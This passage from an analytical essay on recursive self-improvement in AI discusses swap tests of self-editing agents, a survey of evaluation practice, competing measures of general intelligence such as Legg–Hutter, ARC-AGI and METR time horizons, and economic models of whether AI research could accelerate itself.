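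The clade score predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the clade score. With the same number of test attempts, their system's final agent solved 56.7% of the 60 software tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The difference is two tasks, which could easily be luck. The reduction in computing time, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517, is more convincing, though part of it came from running tests and edits in parallel.

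The weak correlation is good evidence against treating a coding score as a measure of the ability to improve. But a clade score doesn't isolate that ability either. An agent that edits itself is both the editor and the code being edited, so its children may do well because it edits skilfully or because its code is easy to build on. Luck also affects the score, since an agent with 20 descendants has more chances of a high score than one with two. A swap test would remove the first problem by giving different agents the same code to edit.

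### What transferring a hyperagent isolates

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the improver can be edited more directly. The system combines a task agent and a "meta agent" in one program. The meta agent is the improver, and it can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed in the main experiments.

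They first ran the system on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. During these runs, the meta agents built themselves tools for tracking scores and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts. In one stored note, a meta agent wrote that the most accurate paper reviewer so far was too harsh, and it planned to combine that reviewer with a more balanced one.

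The researchers then moved the evolved programs to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To measure how well the meta agent could improve task agents, they froze it and let it produce up to 50 new ones. They picked the one that did best on validation tasks and measured its gain on separate test tasks. The gain was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the evolved programs, and zero with the original program.

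On its own, that comparison doesn't isolate the improver, because the evolved task agent moved along with the evolved meta agent. Both scored zero on the new task at first, but as with states A and B, two systems with the same score may not be equally easy to improve. Chen and colleagues therefore did not count the comparison as a swap test.

The November 2026 version of the *Hyperagents* paper also reports what happened when the researchers moved each part separately. The figures are medians over five runs:

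| What came from the earlier runs | Gain on the new task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The first and third rows amount to a swap test, since both start from the original task agent and allow 50 attempts, and only the meta agent differs. The evolved meta agent was clearly better. The gain also appeared on a kind of task that wasn't used to develop it, which the MetaRSI experiment didn't test.

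The experiment doesn't show whether the evolved meta agent was better at improving a working grader or only at fixing output formats. The original task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and its underlying language model may have been able to grade proofs reasonably well from the start. Fixing the format could therefore have raised the score a lot quickly. Equal numbers of attempts also don't ensure equal computing, because a meta agent that consults a memory and a score log may do more work in each attempt.

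A longer experiment suggests that the advantage was largely a head start. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 attempts and let the meta agents keep changing themselves, programs that began with the evolved version reached 0.64 and those that began with the original reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### How often researchers run these tests

To find out how common such evidence is, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants in titles and abstracts. The search ran up to 17 October 2026 and found 173 papers. Of these, 114 described a working improvement loop, tested it and claimed some improvement. In 90 of the 114, the researchers called their own system recursive self-improvement, and in the other 24 they used the phrase only to motivate the work.

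An AI assistant made the first pass through all 114 papers. A person then independently coded a random sample of 30, one of which later dropped out as ineligible, and a third reader settled the disagreements. The results for some of the main checks were:

| What researchers reported | The 90 studies | Human-coded sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation at least partly outside the development tasks, or with the separation unstated | 90% | 83% |
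| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| A comparison system with a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| An audit of two or more runs of the whole loop | 22% | 14% |
| A null control | 19% | 28% |
| An acceptance rule that allows for noise | 19% | 14% |

Seven studies in the human-coded sample used the phrase only as motivation. Among the other 22, the shares were 45% for unused tasks and 14% for audited repeat runs, so the gap doesn't depend on including those seven.

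Researchers claimed a better improver in 26 of the 90 studies and reported a related comparison in 23 of those. The proposed system did better in 22 of the 23, but only four studies used a swap test with matched budgets. Three more started both improvers from the same system without stating that the budgets matched, and seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run. The other nine used different comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator or running a rival method.

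STOP and MetaRSI are two of the four. The others are Sivia, a system that learns to draw, and MASS, in which a single model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Sivia and MASS both reported that the later improver did better. The evidence from MASS is weaker, because its gains were in scores given by model judges, while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

When researchers compared development scores with an outside audit, the audit often showed smaller gains. Chen and colleagues found that gains carried over only partly or not at all in 24 of the 114 studies. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another self-editing coding agent, raised its score on 60 development tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart traces, kept lowering its error rate on the data that guided it, while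 its successive gains on outside benchmarks fell from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then to 0.38. These cases don't give a failure rate for the field, because most papers don't report both kinds of score in a comparable way.

In the random sample, the AI assistant's first-pass codes matched the final human-settled codes on only 81% of items. The third reader sided with the human coder in 174 of the 177 disagreements. Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and had the assistant recode the affected items, but nobody individually checked most of the codes for the other 85 studies. Judging by the sample, these codes seem to overstate independent evaluation, so the share of the 90 studies that used untouched tasks may be well below 60%. The sample is also small, and its 14% figure for audited repeat runs is based on four studies, with a 95% interval from 5% to 31%.

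The count of swap tests is more reliable because a person coded all the improver comparisons without seeing the earlier codes. But the two sets of codes agreed on the type of comparison in only 81% of cases before the researchers resolved the differences. The count also leaves out any swap tests that researchers ran but did not report.

A search for one phrase also doesn't cover all research on self-improving systems. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same rules to 20 well-known works selected by another survey, most of which their search had missed. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had compared an earlier improver with a later one using the same starting point and a matched budget. Practice may also be changing quickly. Researchers posted 64 of the 90 studies after the end of August 2026, and the version of *Hyperagents* that tests the meta agent on its own is dated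 3 November, after the search had closed.

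## Whether general improvement can be measured for machines

A swap test can show that one improver produces better systems than another, but only on the tasks in the audit. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are about systems that become more intelligent in general. Suppose a change moves an AI system's scores on three tasks like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
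|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| After | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The system has improved if the tasks are weighted equally, but it has got worse if the third task counts three times as much as each of the others. The average rises whenever the third task's weight is less than twice the first's. More testing wouldn't settle whether the system has improved, because the scores aren't in doubt.

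Scores can also be multiplied. If a job requires the system to succeed at all three tasks, and failures are independent, its chance of finishing the job is the product of the three scores, which is 0.12 both before and after the change.

A change that raises at least one score and lowers none will raise the average whatever positive weights are used, so it counts as an improvement without a choice of weights. A change that only makes a program faster is usually of this kind. But if Yampolskiy is roughly right that changes to general-purpose software help in some areas and hurt in others, changes that lower no score are uncommon, and anyone who says that a system has become more intelligent will usually have to justify a set of weights.

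### A score over every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid picking tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a coin-guessing contest. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence is

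Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.

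There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct, and agents likewise score higher on Υ if they expect simple patterns.

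The measure ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine is useless in the others. A crude learner that records which actions brought reward after each observation would score higher. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no computer can run, has the highest possible score.

Nobody can compute Υ either, because finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require trying all the shorter ones. Some of these never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, and testing agents on a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test of this kind.

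Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence can't be computed, and they defend it by comparing it with randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but if "random" meant passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The date program similarly passed its tests by storing the answers. Their argument is a good reason to distinguish intelligence from any one test of it, but a self-improvement loop still needs a test it can run.

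### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the "reference machine" that runs it, which is roughly the language it's written in. Switching to another reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, because a program can translate from one machine to the other. Those bits matter little when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but they can greatly affect how agents rank, because ten extra bits can change a task's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the three-task example, tripling one task's weight relative to the others reversed the result.

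Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In their example, the first action decides everything, with one choice bringing the maximum reward forever and the other bringing none. For any agent that always starts with the same action, there is an environment of this kind in which that action is the bad choice. A suitable reference machine makes the description of this environment so short that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. The agent then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This machine can still run any program written for the original one with only about ten extra bits.

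AIXI can score almost zero on Legg–Hutter intelligence when the measure uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped define, is "entirely subjective".

The result concerns the worst case, and the machines in the proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are simple or natural without relying on another machine, and Leike and Hutter describe one attempt that failed. Others doubt the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic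 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which weighting by simplicity is just one choice among many.

### No free lunch

A finite set of problems can all be treated equally, but then no system is better than any other. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a search method does better on one class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. Their earlier working paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, states that all search methods perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible problems.

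A similar theorem covers prediction. Suppose a program has seen four answers, all "yes", and has to predict the fifth. If all 32 possible sequences of five yes-or-no answers are equally likely, the fifth answer is as likely to be "no" as "yes". A program that expects patterns to continue will then be right half the time on average, as will one that expects them to break. A self-improving system could not raise that average by changing how it predicts.

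The usual reply is that real problems do not come from a uniform distribution. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under such a distribution, the data a learner has seen provide no evidence about the data it hasn't seen. If the world were like that, nobody could learn from experience.

According to a sharper version of the theorem, all search methods tie on a finite set of equally weighted problems exactly when shuffling the outcomes among a problem's options always produces a problem in the set. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) builds on this version. Few sets meet the condition. If each problem has three options, each good or bad, there are eight possible problems and 255 non-empty sets of them, but only 15 of those sets meet the condition. With four options, only 31 of 65,535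 sets do. The set of real landscapes doesn't meet it either, because randomly shuffling the heights on a map produces spikes and pits unlike any place on Earth.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. I find this convincing. One system can be better than another across the problems that arise in practice, even though none is better across all conceivable problems. A measure of general improvement should therefore give some problems more weight than others, but this argument doesn't establish how much weight each should get.

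### Measuring how well a system learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet thinks it is a mistake to measure skill itself, because a developer can increase it with more training data or build it in by hand. His definition takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two programs both learn to convert dates from an unfamiliar calendar with 90% accuracy, they have the same skill, but one that needs ten examples has learned much more efficiently than one that needs 10,000.

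A test of how well a system learns is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires than a test of skill is. Legg and Hutter quote an old definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which would also describe a good improver fairly well. But a system could learn the rules of new games quickly without knowing how to redesign itself.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this efficiency. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses turn-based games with no instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, counts the actions a system takes to solve a game it hasn't seen before. A system beats the test if it needs no more actions than people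 do, on average across a private set of games.

AI systems now come close to the maximum score on these tests. In the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the foundation that runs the tests. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%.

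However, the scores depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Two similar settings had earlier tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. The harness is part of the task system, so an agent that gave itself these settings would have improved. But it would be odd to call the agent three times as intelligent, because it would only have stopped discarding its earlier work.

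A higher benchmark score needn't mean that any one underlying ability has increased, because many design choices can affect it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading competition entry that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. The entry used a large open-weight model compressed to fit the permitted hardware, kept files of confirmed and rejected rules, and had one agent revise the solutions of others. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices rather than any single one.

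Efficiency also has several parts, including data, time, computing and risk. *ARC-AGI-3* reduces them all to the number of actions, which it calls an "opinionated decision". By that count, an agent can be very efficient even if it computes for an hour before each move. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore also shows the cost per task, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness did better on both actions and cost at its highest reasoning setting than at its medium setting. It scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest setting and 38.6% for $48,090 at the medium one, because more reasoning per move led to far fewer moves. When one system uses fewer actions but another costs less, someone has to decide how much weight to give each measure.

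Another question is whether the definition of intelligence should include efficiency. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just for having a smaller brain. This is a reason to ignore how much computing power an agent uses, but not how much experience it needs, and their own measure rewards agents that learn quickly from data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

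*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that ARC-AGI measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. The recent scores make this worry more pressing, because puzzles test learning well only while they are unfamiliar, and developers have now spent years building systems for puzzles of this kind. Like any fixed test, ARC-AGI-3 also can't measure much more improvement once scores are near 100%.

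### A rate of self-improvement

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, proposes to measure improvement itself. Researchers test an agent on a "battery" of tasks, let it improve itself until it has used up a fixed computing budget R, and then test it again. The self-improvement rate is

κ = (score after − score before) / R

If the score rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while the agent uses a billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), the rate is 0.10 per billion tokens. If another billion tokens raise the score to 0.54, the rate has fallen to 0.04. The rate divides the change in score by the tokens used, so an agent can't look like a fast improver just because it had a huge number of tokens available.

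The proposal assumes that one number can summarise the battery. Chojecki requires this number to have a standard range, rise with success on tasks, break down by task family, and remain stable when researchers use only a sample of the tasks. Weighted averages with very different weights seem to meet all four conditions, so κ for the system with three tasks could be positive or negative depending on the weights.

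He asks that a candidate for artificial general intelligence have a positive rate in every family of tasks. This largely removes the need to choose weights between families, but a positive rate in every family is hard to establish from noisy scores. Suppose a system's true improvement in each of 20 families is one standard error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all 20 measured changes are positive is about 3%. If the true improvement in each family is two standard errors, the chance is 63%.

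In Chojecki's formal version of the loop, the agent practises on tasks drawn from the battery, so researchers would need separate audit tasks for the before and after scores.

Even with a perfect battery of tests, κ measures how fast the system is improving, not whether its improver is getting better, so it can't replace a swap test. Chojecki calls a rate that stays positive across kinds of task "ignition", but the rate would also stay positive forever in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, which never produces an explosion.

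Chojecki also derives a condition under which one small step of training should raise the score:

ρ > (ηL / 2) × (ρ² + 1/G + 1/V)

ρ is how well the agent's internal judgment agrees with the battery, η is the step size, and L limits how sharply the score can curve. G and V are the signal-to-noise ratios of the agent's attempts and of its checker. Suppose ρ is 0.8, ηL is 0.1 and G is 0.1. If the checker's signal equals its noise, V is 1, the right side is about 0.58, and the condition holds. If V falls to 0.1, the right side rises to 1.03 and improvement is no longer guaranteed.

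The mathematics supports the advice to strengthen the checker when training stalls. However, it requires a differentiable score, so it applies to training a model's weights but not directly to editing code. It also assumes that the checker's systematic bias is negligible, which is unlikely when a model judges its own work.

### Order and distance

A forecast of an explosion needs more than a ranking of versions from worse to better. It also has to compare the sizes of the gains. Here are five successive versions of a system, measured on three scales:

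| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 to the power of the score | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Square root of the score | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 | 2.24 |

All three scales rank the versions in the same order, but progress is steady on the first, accelerating on the second and slowing on the third.

Two measures of a computer's abilities can show different patterns of growth even when both are useful. Suppose a computer doubles in speed every year. The number of square roots it can calculate per second also doubles, but the number of days ahead that it can forecast the weather might rise by only a fixed amount each year, because small errors in a forecast grow exponentially.

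In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced task time horizons as an attempt at a more meaningful scale. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, and a model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike the points on most benchmarks, hours have a true zero and equal units, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice as long as another. METR first estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

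That is exponential growth in hours, but not necessarily in ability. Suppose an agent has the same chance of ruining its work in every hour. If that chance is 10%, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes 6.6 hours. Halving the hourly chance of failure to 5% raises this 50% horizon to 13.5 hours, and halving it again raises it to 27.4. For people who want to hand over long projects, the agent's usefulness doubles each time, but its success rate on one-hour jobs rises only from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%.

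A shorter doubling time would therefore show that the length of tasks AI can do was growing faster, but not that intelligence was accelerating. The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. The original tasks were mostly about software, and a program could score their results, so they give little weight to work that is hard to specify or check.

Combined benchmark indices face the problem of weights more directly. Some are simply weighted averages. The research group Epoch AI uses a statistical model instead for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The model assumes that an AI system's score on a benchmark is roughly

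1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. If a is 1, a system two units below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, one at that difficulty scores 50%, and one two units above it scores 88%. The index can compare systems that took different tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale when systems outgrow the old ones.

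The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences between scores may be more meaningful than ratios. If one shape of curve fits both easy and hard benchmarks well, ten points correspond to a similar change in the odds of success near the bottom of the scale and near the top. Acceleration on such an index is better evidence than acceleration in raw percentages, though a different shape of curve would stretch the scale. The index also assumes that a single number, C, describes a system reasonably well, which is doubtful if some of the system's abilities are improving while others are getting worse.

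### Direction without a definition

Human intelligence evolved by natural selection, which requires no definition or measure of intelligence. A genetic variant spreads if its carriers leave more descendants than their rivals in the same environment. Developers could copy this process by keeping whichever version of a system wins more games or customers, without needing a theory of intelligence.

However, selection favours only traits that help in the current environment. Fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes over many generations, since sight no longer helped them. Most lineages never became highly intelligent, because selection favours intelligence only where it increases the number of descendants overall. Similarly, an AI system selected for its ability to attract customers might become more agreeable instead of more capable.

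A series of victories need not lead anywhere, either. Suppose a loop replaces the current version with any version that does better on at least two of three tasks:

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose a self-improvement loop tests versions on three tasks and accepts a new version if it beats the current one on at least two. B beats A on tasks 2 and 3, C beats B on tasks 1 and 3, and A beats C on tasks 1 and 2. The loop could cycle through these versions forever and record an improvement every time. Side-blotched lizards show a similar pattern, as each of the three types of male has an advantage over one of the others. Scoring versions by a weighted average with fixed weights would prevent the cycle, even if the weights were somewhat arbitrary, because each accepted version would need a higher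 score than the last.

### What human tests rely on

Psychologists don't agree on a definition of intelligence either, but in 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across most mental tests, and they call the common factor behind these correlations *g*. The correlations make the choice of weights much less important, because most sensible sets of weights will put people in a similar order.

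Human intelligence tests don't measure how much more intelligent one person is than another. Test makers convert a person's rank among people of the same age into an IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people their age, not that they are 30% more intelligent than average.

AI models' scores show a common factor too. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the scores were positively correlated, with a strong general factor. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The models in both studies are long out of date. Many public models are also variants of a few originals, so 591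 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would. The common factor may also have a different cause than it does in people, because models trained with more data and computing power tend to be better at almost everything.

Legg and Hutter identify another difference. Intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the test taker isn't just a collection of special tricks for answering that kind of question. This assumption is safe for people, but a programmer could build a machine that is just that, and it might get a respectable IQ score and be useless at anything else. A self-improvement loop that selects for test scores could produce such a machine by accident.

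The main difficulty for self-improvement is that these correlations come from comparing different systems, while the loop changes a single system, in which raising one score may not raise the others. Taller people weigh more on average, but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. Average IQ scores rose by several points per decade over much of the twentieth century, but the gains were far larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic. Psychologists still disagree about whether people became more intelligent.

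The little evidence on systems that change themselves suggests that their gains are partly general. Only some of the gains made by the Mendel and Darwin Gödel Machines carried over to other benchmarks, even though gains should carry over most easily in programming. To find out whether one number can describe self-improvement, researchers could score such systems before and after many of their changes to themselves, using a wide range of tasks that were not used to select those changes. If scores on the different tasks rose and fell together, the weight given to each task would seldom affect whether a change counted as an improvement.

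## Whether improvements compound: growth conditions and evidence from AI companies

A loop can improve a system in every round without causing an explosion, as in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains. If the first round adds 10 points to a score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 20 points. If each later round adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, ten rounds add about 260 points. The outcome depends on whether each gain continues to be larger than the last, assuming that a point represents the same amount of improvement at every level of the scale.

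A better improver doesn't guarantee a ratio above 1. MetaRSI's updated improver won its swap test, but the gains still shrank from term to term. Compounding requires the improver to get better faster than the remaining improvements get harder.

### The bootstrap fallacy

For decades, the growing difficulty of further improvement stopped programs from continuing to improve themselves. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes how repeated failures led many AI researchers to dismiss unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Learning programs would work for a while, then stop improving at a disappointingly low level. Lenat's Eurisko and its predecessor, AM, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they also stalled.

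One explanation is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions about which patterns are likely. Strong assumptions let it learn quickly, but they restrict what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck on a solution that no small change improves. Weak assumptions leave it too many possibilities to search. On this view, any learner fast enough to be useful will eventually reach the limit of what its assumptions allow it to learn.

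Hall's best reply is a comparison with science. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and may become too set in their ways to see a better theory. But other scientists start from different assumptions, and the community can keep those that fit the world. Hall sees no upper limit on what science can learn in the long run. He argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines that works as science does.

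He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would start more slowly than some people feared, because it would require a community of AIs as capable as research scientists. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but he was wrong about programming.

The reply counters the claim that every learner must reach a limit. It doesn't show that gains compound, because the number of scientists has also grown. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Whether AI research can speed itself up depends partly on whether better AI can supply that extra effort.

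### An equation for research that speeds itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. With L as the amount of research labour, A grows at the rate

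dA/dt = L^λ × A^a

If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for example because they duplicate one another's work. If a is below 1, the percentage growth of A falls over time unless L rises, because each further percentage increase in A takes more research than the last.

AI adds a second route from A back to its own growth. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. Let b be the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements when AI capability rises by 1%, and let c be the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1%. With the number of people and chips held constant, growth accelerates if

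a + b × c > 1

Suppose a and c are both 0.5. If b is 0.8, the sum is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7%. If b is 1.2, the sum is 1.1, and each doubling raises it by about 7%. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

The same condition can be written as a single number, the strength of the loop:

s = b × c / (1 − a) > 1

In the two examples, s is 0.8 and 1.2. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, which it calls a reproduction number. An epidemic likewise grows only if each infected person infects more than one other person on average.

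A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference, because companies keep adding staff and chips. If those inputs grow steadily, the equations imply that feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 + s + s² + …, or 1/(1 − s). When s is 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays there, just as the first 10 points became 20. A company could therefore find that AI had doubled its rate of progress, even though progress would slow down if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

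### Where the estimates put AI research

Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that a alone is below 1 for software and AI algorithms, so self-sustaining acceleration would require additional feedback. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that engineers have reported, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. That would make s about 0.6, which is below the threshold but enough to multiply the pace of progress by about 2.5 in the long run.

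They also find that the effect has been getting stronger, so the loop could cross the threshold later. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The data are poor. One estimate puts growth in overall algorithmic efficiency at 3.5-fold a year and another puts it at tenfold, and there are no public figures for the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI models.

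Crossing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee that growth stayed above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts AI can't improve use most of the resources.

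### The time each loop takes

Some forecasts predict growth that would become infinite by a particular date if it continued. The philosopher Toby Ord examines what this would require. In the standard equation, capability x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power. If the power is 2 and x starts at 1, then x = 1/(1 − t) at time t. It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has no finite value at t = 1. The curve might describe part of the real process, though nobody expects that process to reach infinity.

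Ord points out that this equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI developers improve their systems in steps. If each new generation takes a year, capability will be finite on any given date, even if every generation is a thousand times better than the last. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. If generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and capability would grow without limit in that time even if each generation gained only one point.

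Long training runs and slow experiments would therefore prevent capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it could still grow faster than any exponential.

### Whether chips limit the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for thinking and coding and five for running experiments on chips. The project would take 5.5 days if AI did the thinking and coding ten times as fast, and five days if AI did them instantly. On this view, computing power limits the speed-up to a factor of two, however capable the AI is.

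The opposing view is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose more informative ones, test ideas on small models, and stop failing runs early. If so, better research decisions can partly make up for having fewer chips, and the five days of experiments would shrink too.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and research labor can replace each other. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got different results from each. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

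The question matters because experiments use so much computing power. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which keeps raising the limit on experiments. Better AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but that feedback loop is slower than one that relies on software improvements alone.

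### TasteVal: judgement as a substitute for chips

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how much computing power good judgement can save. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, a "Researcher", a person or a model, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same one every time, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

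The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

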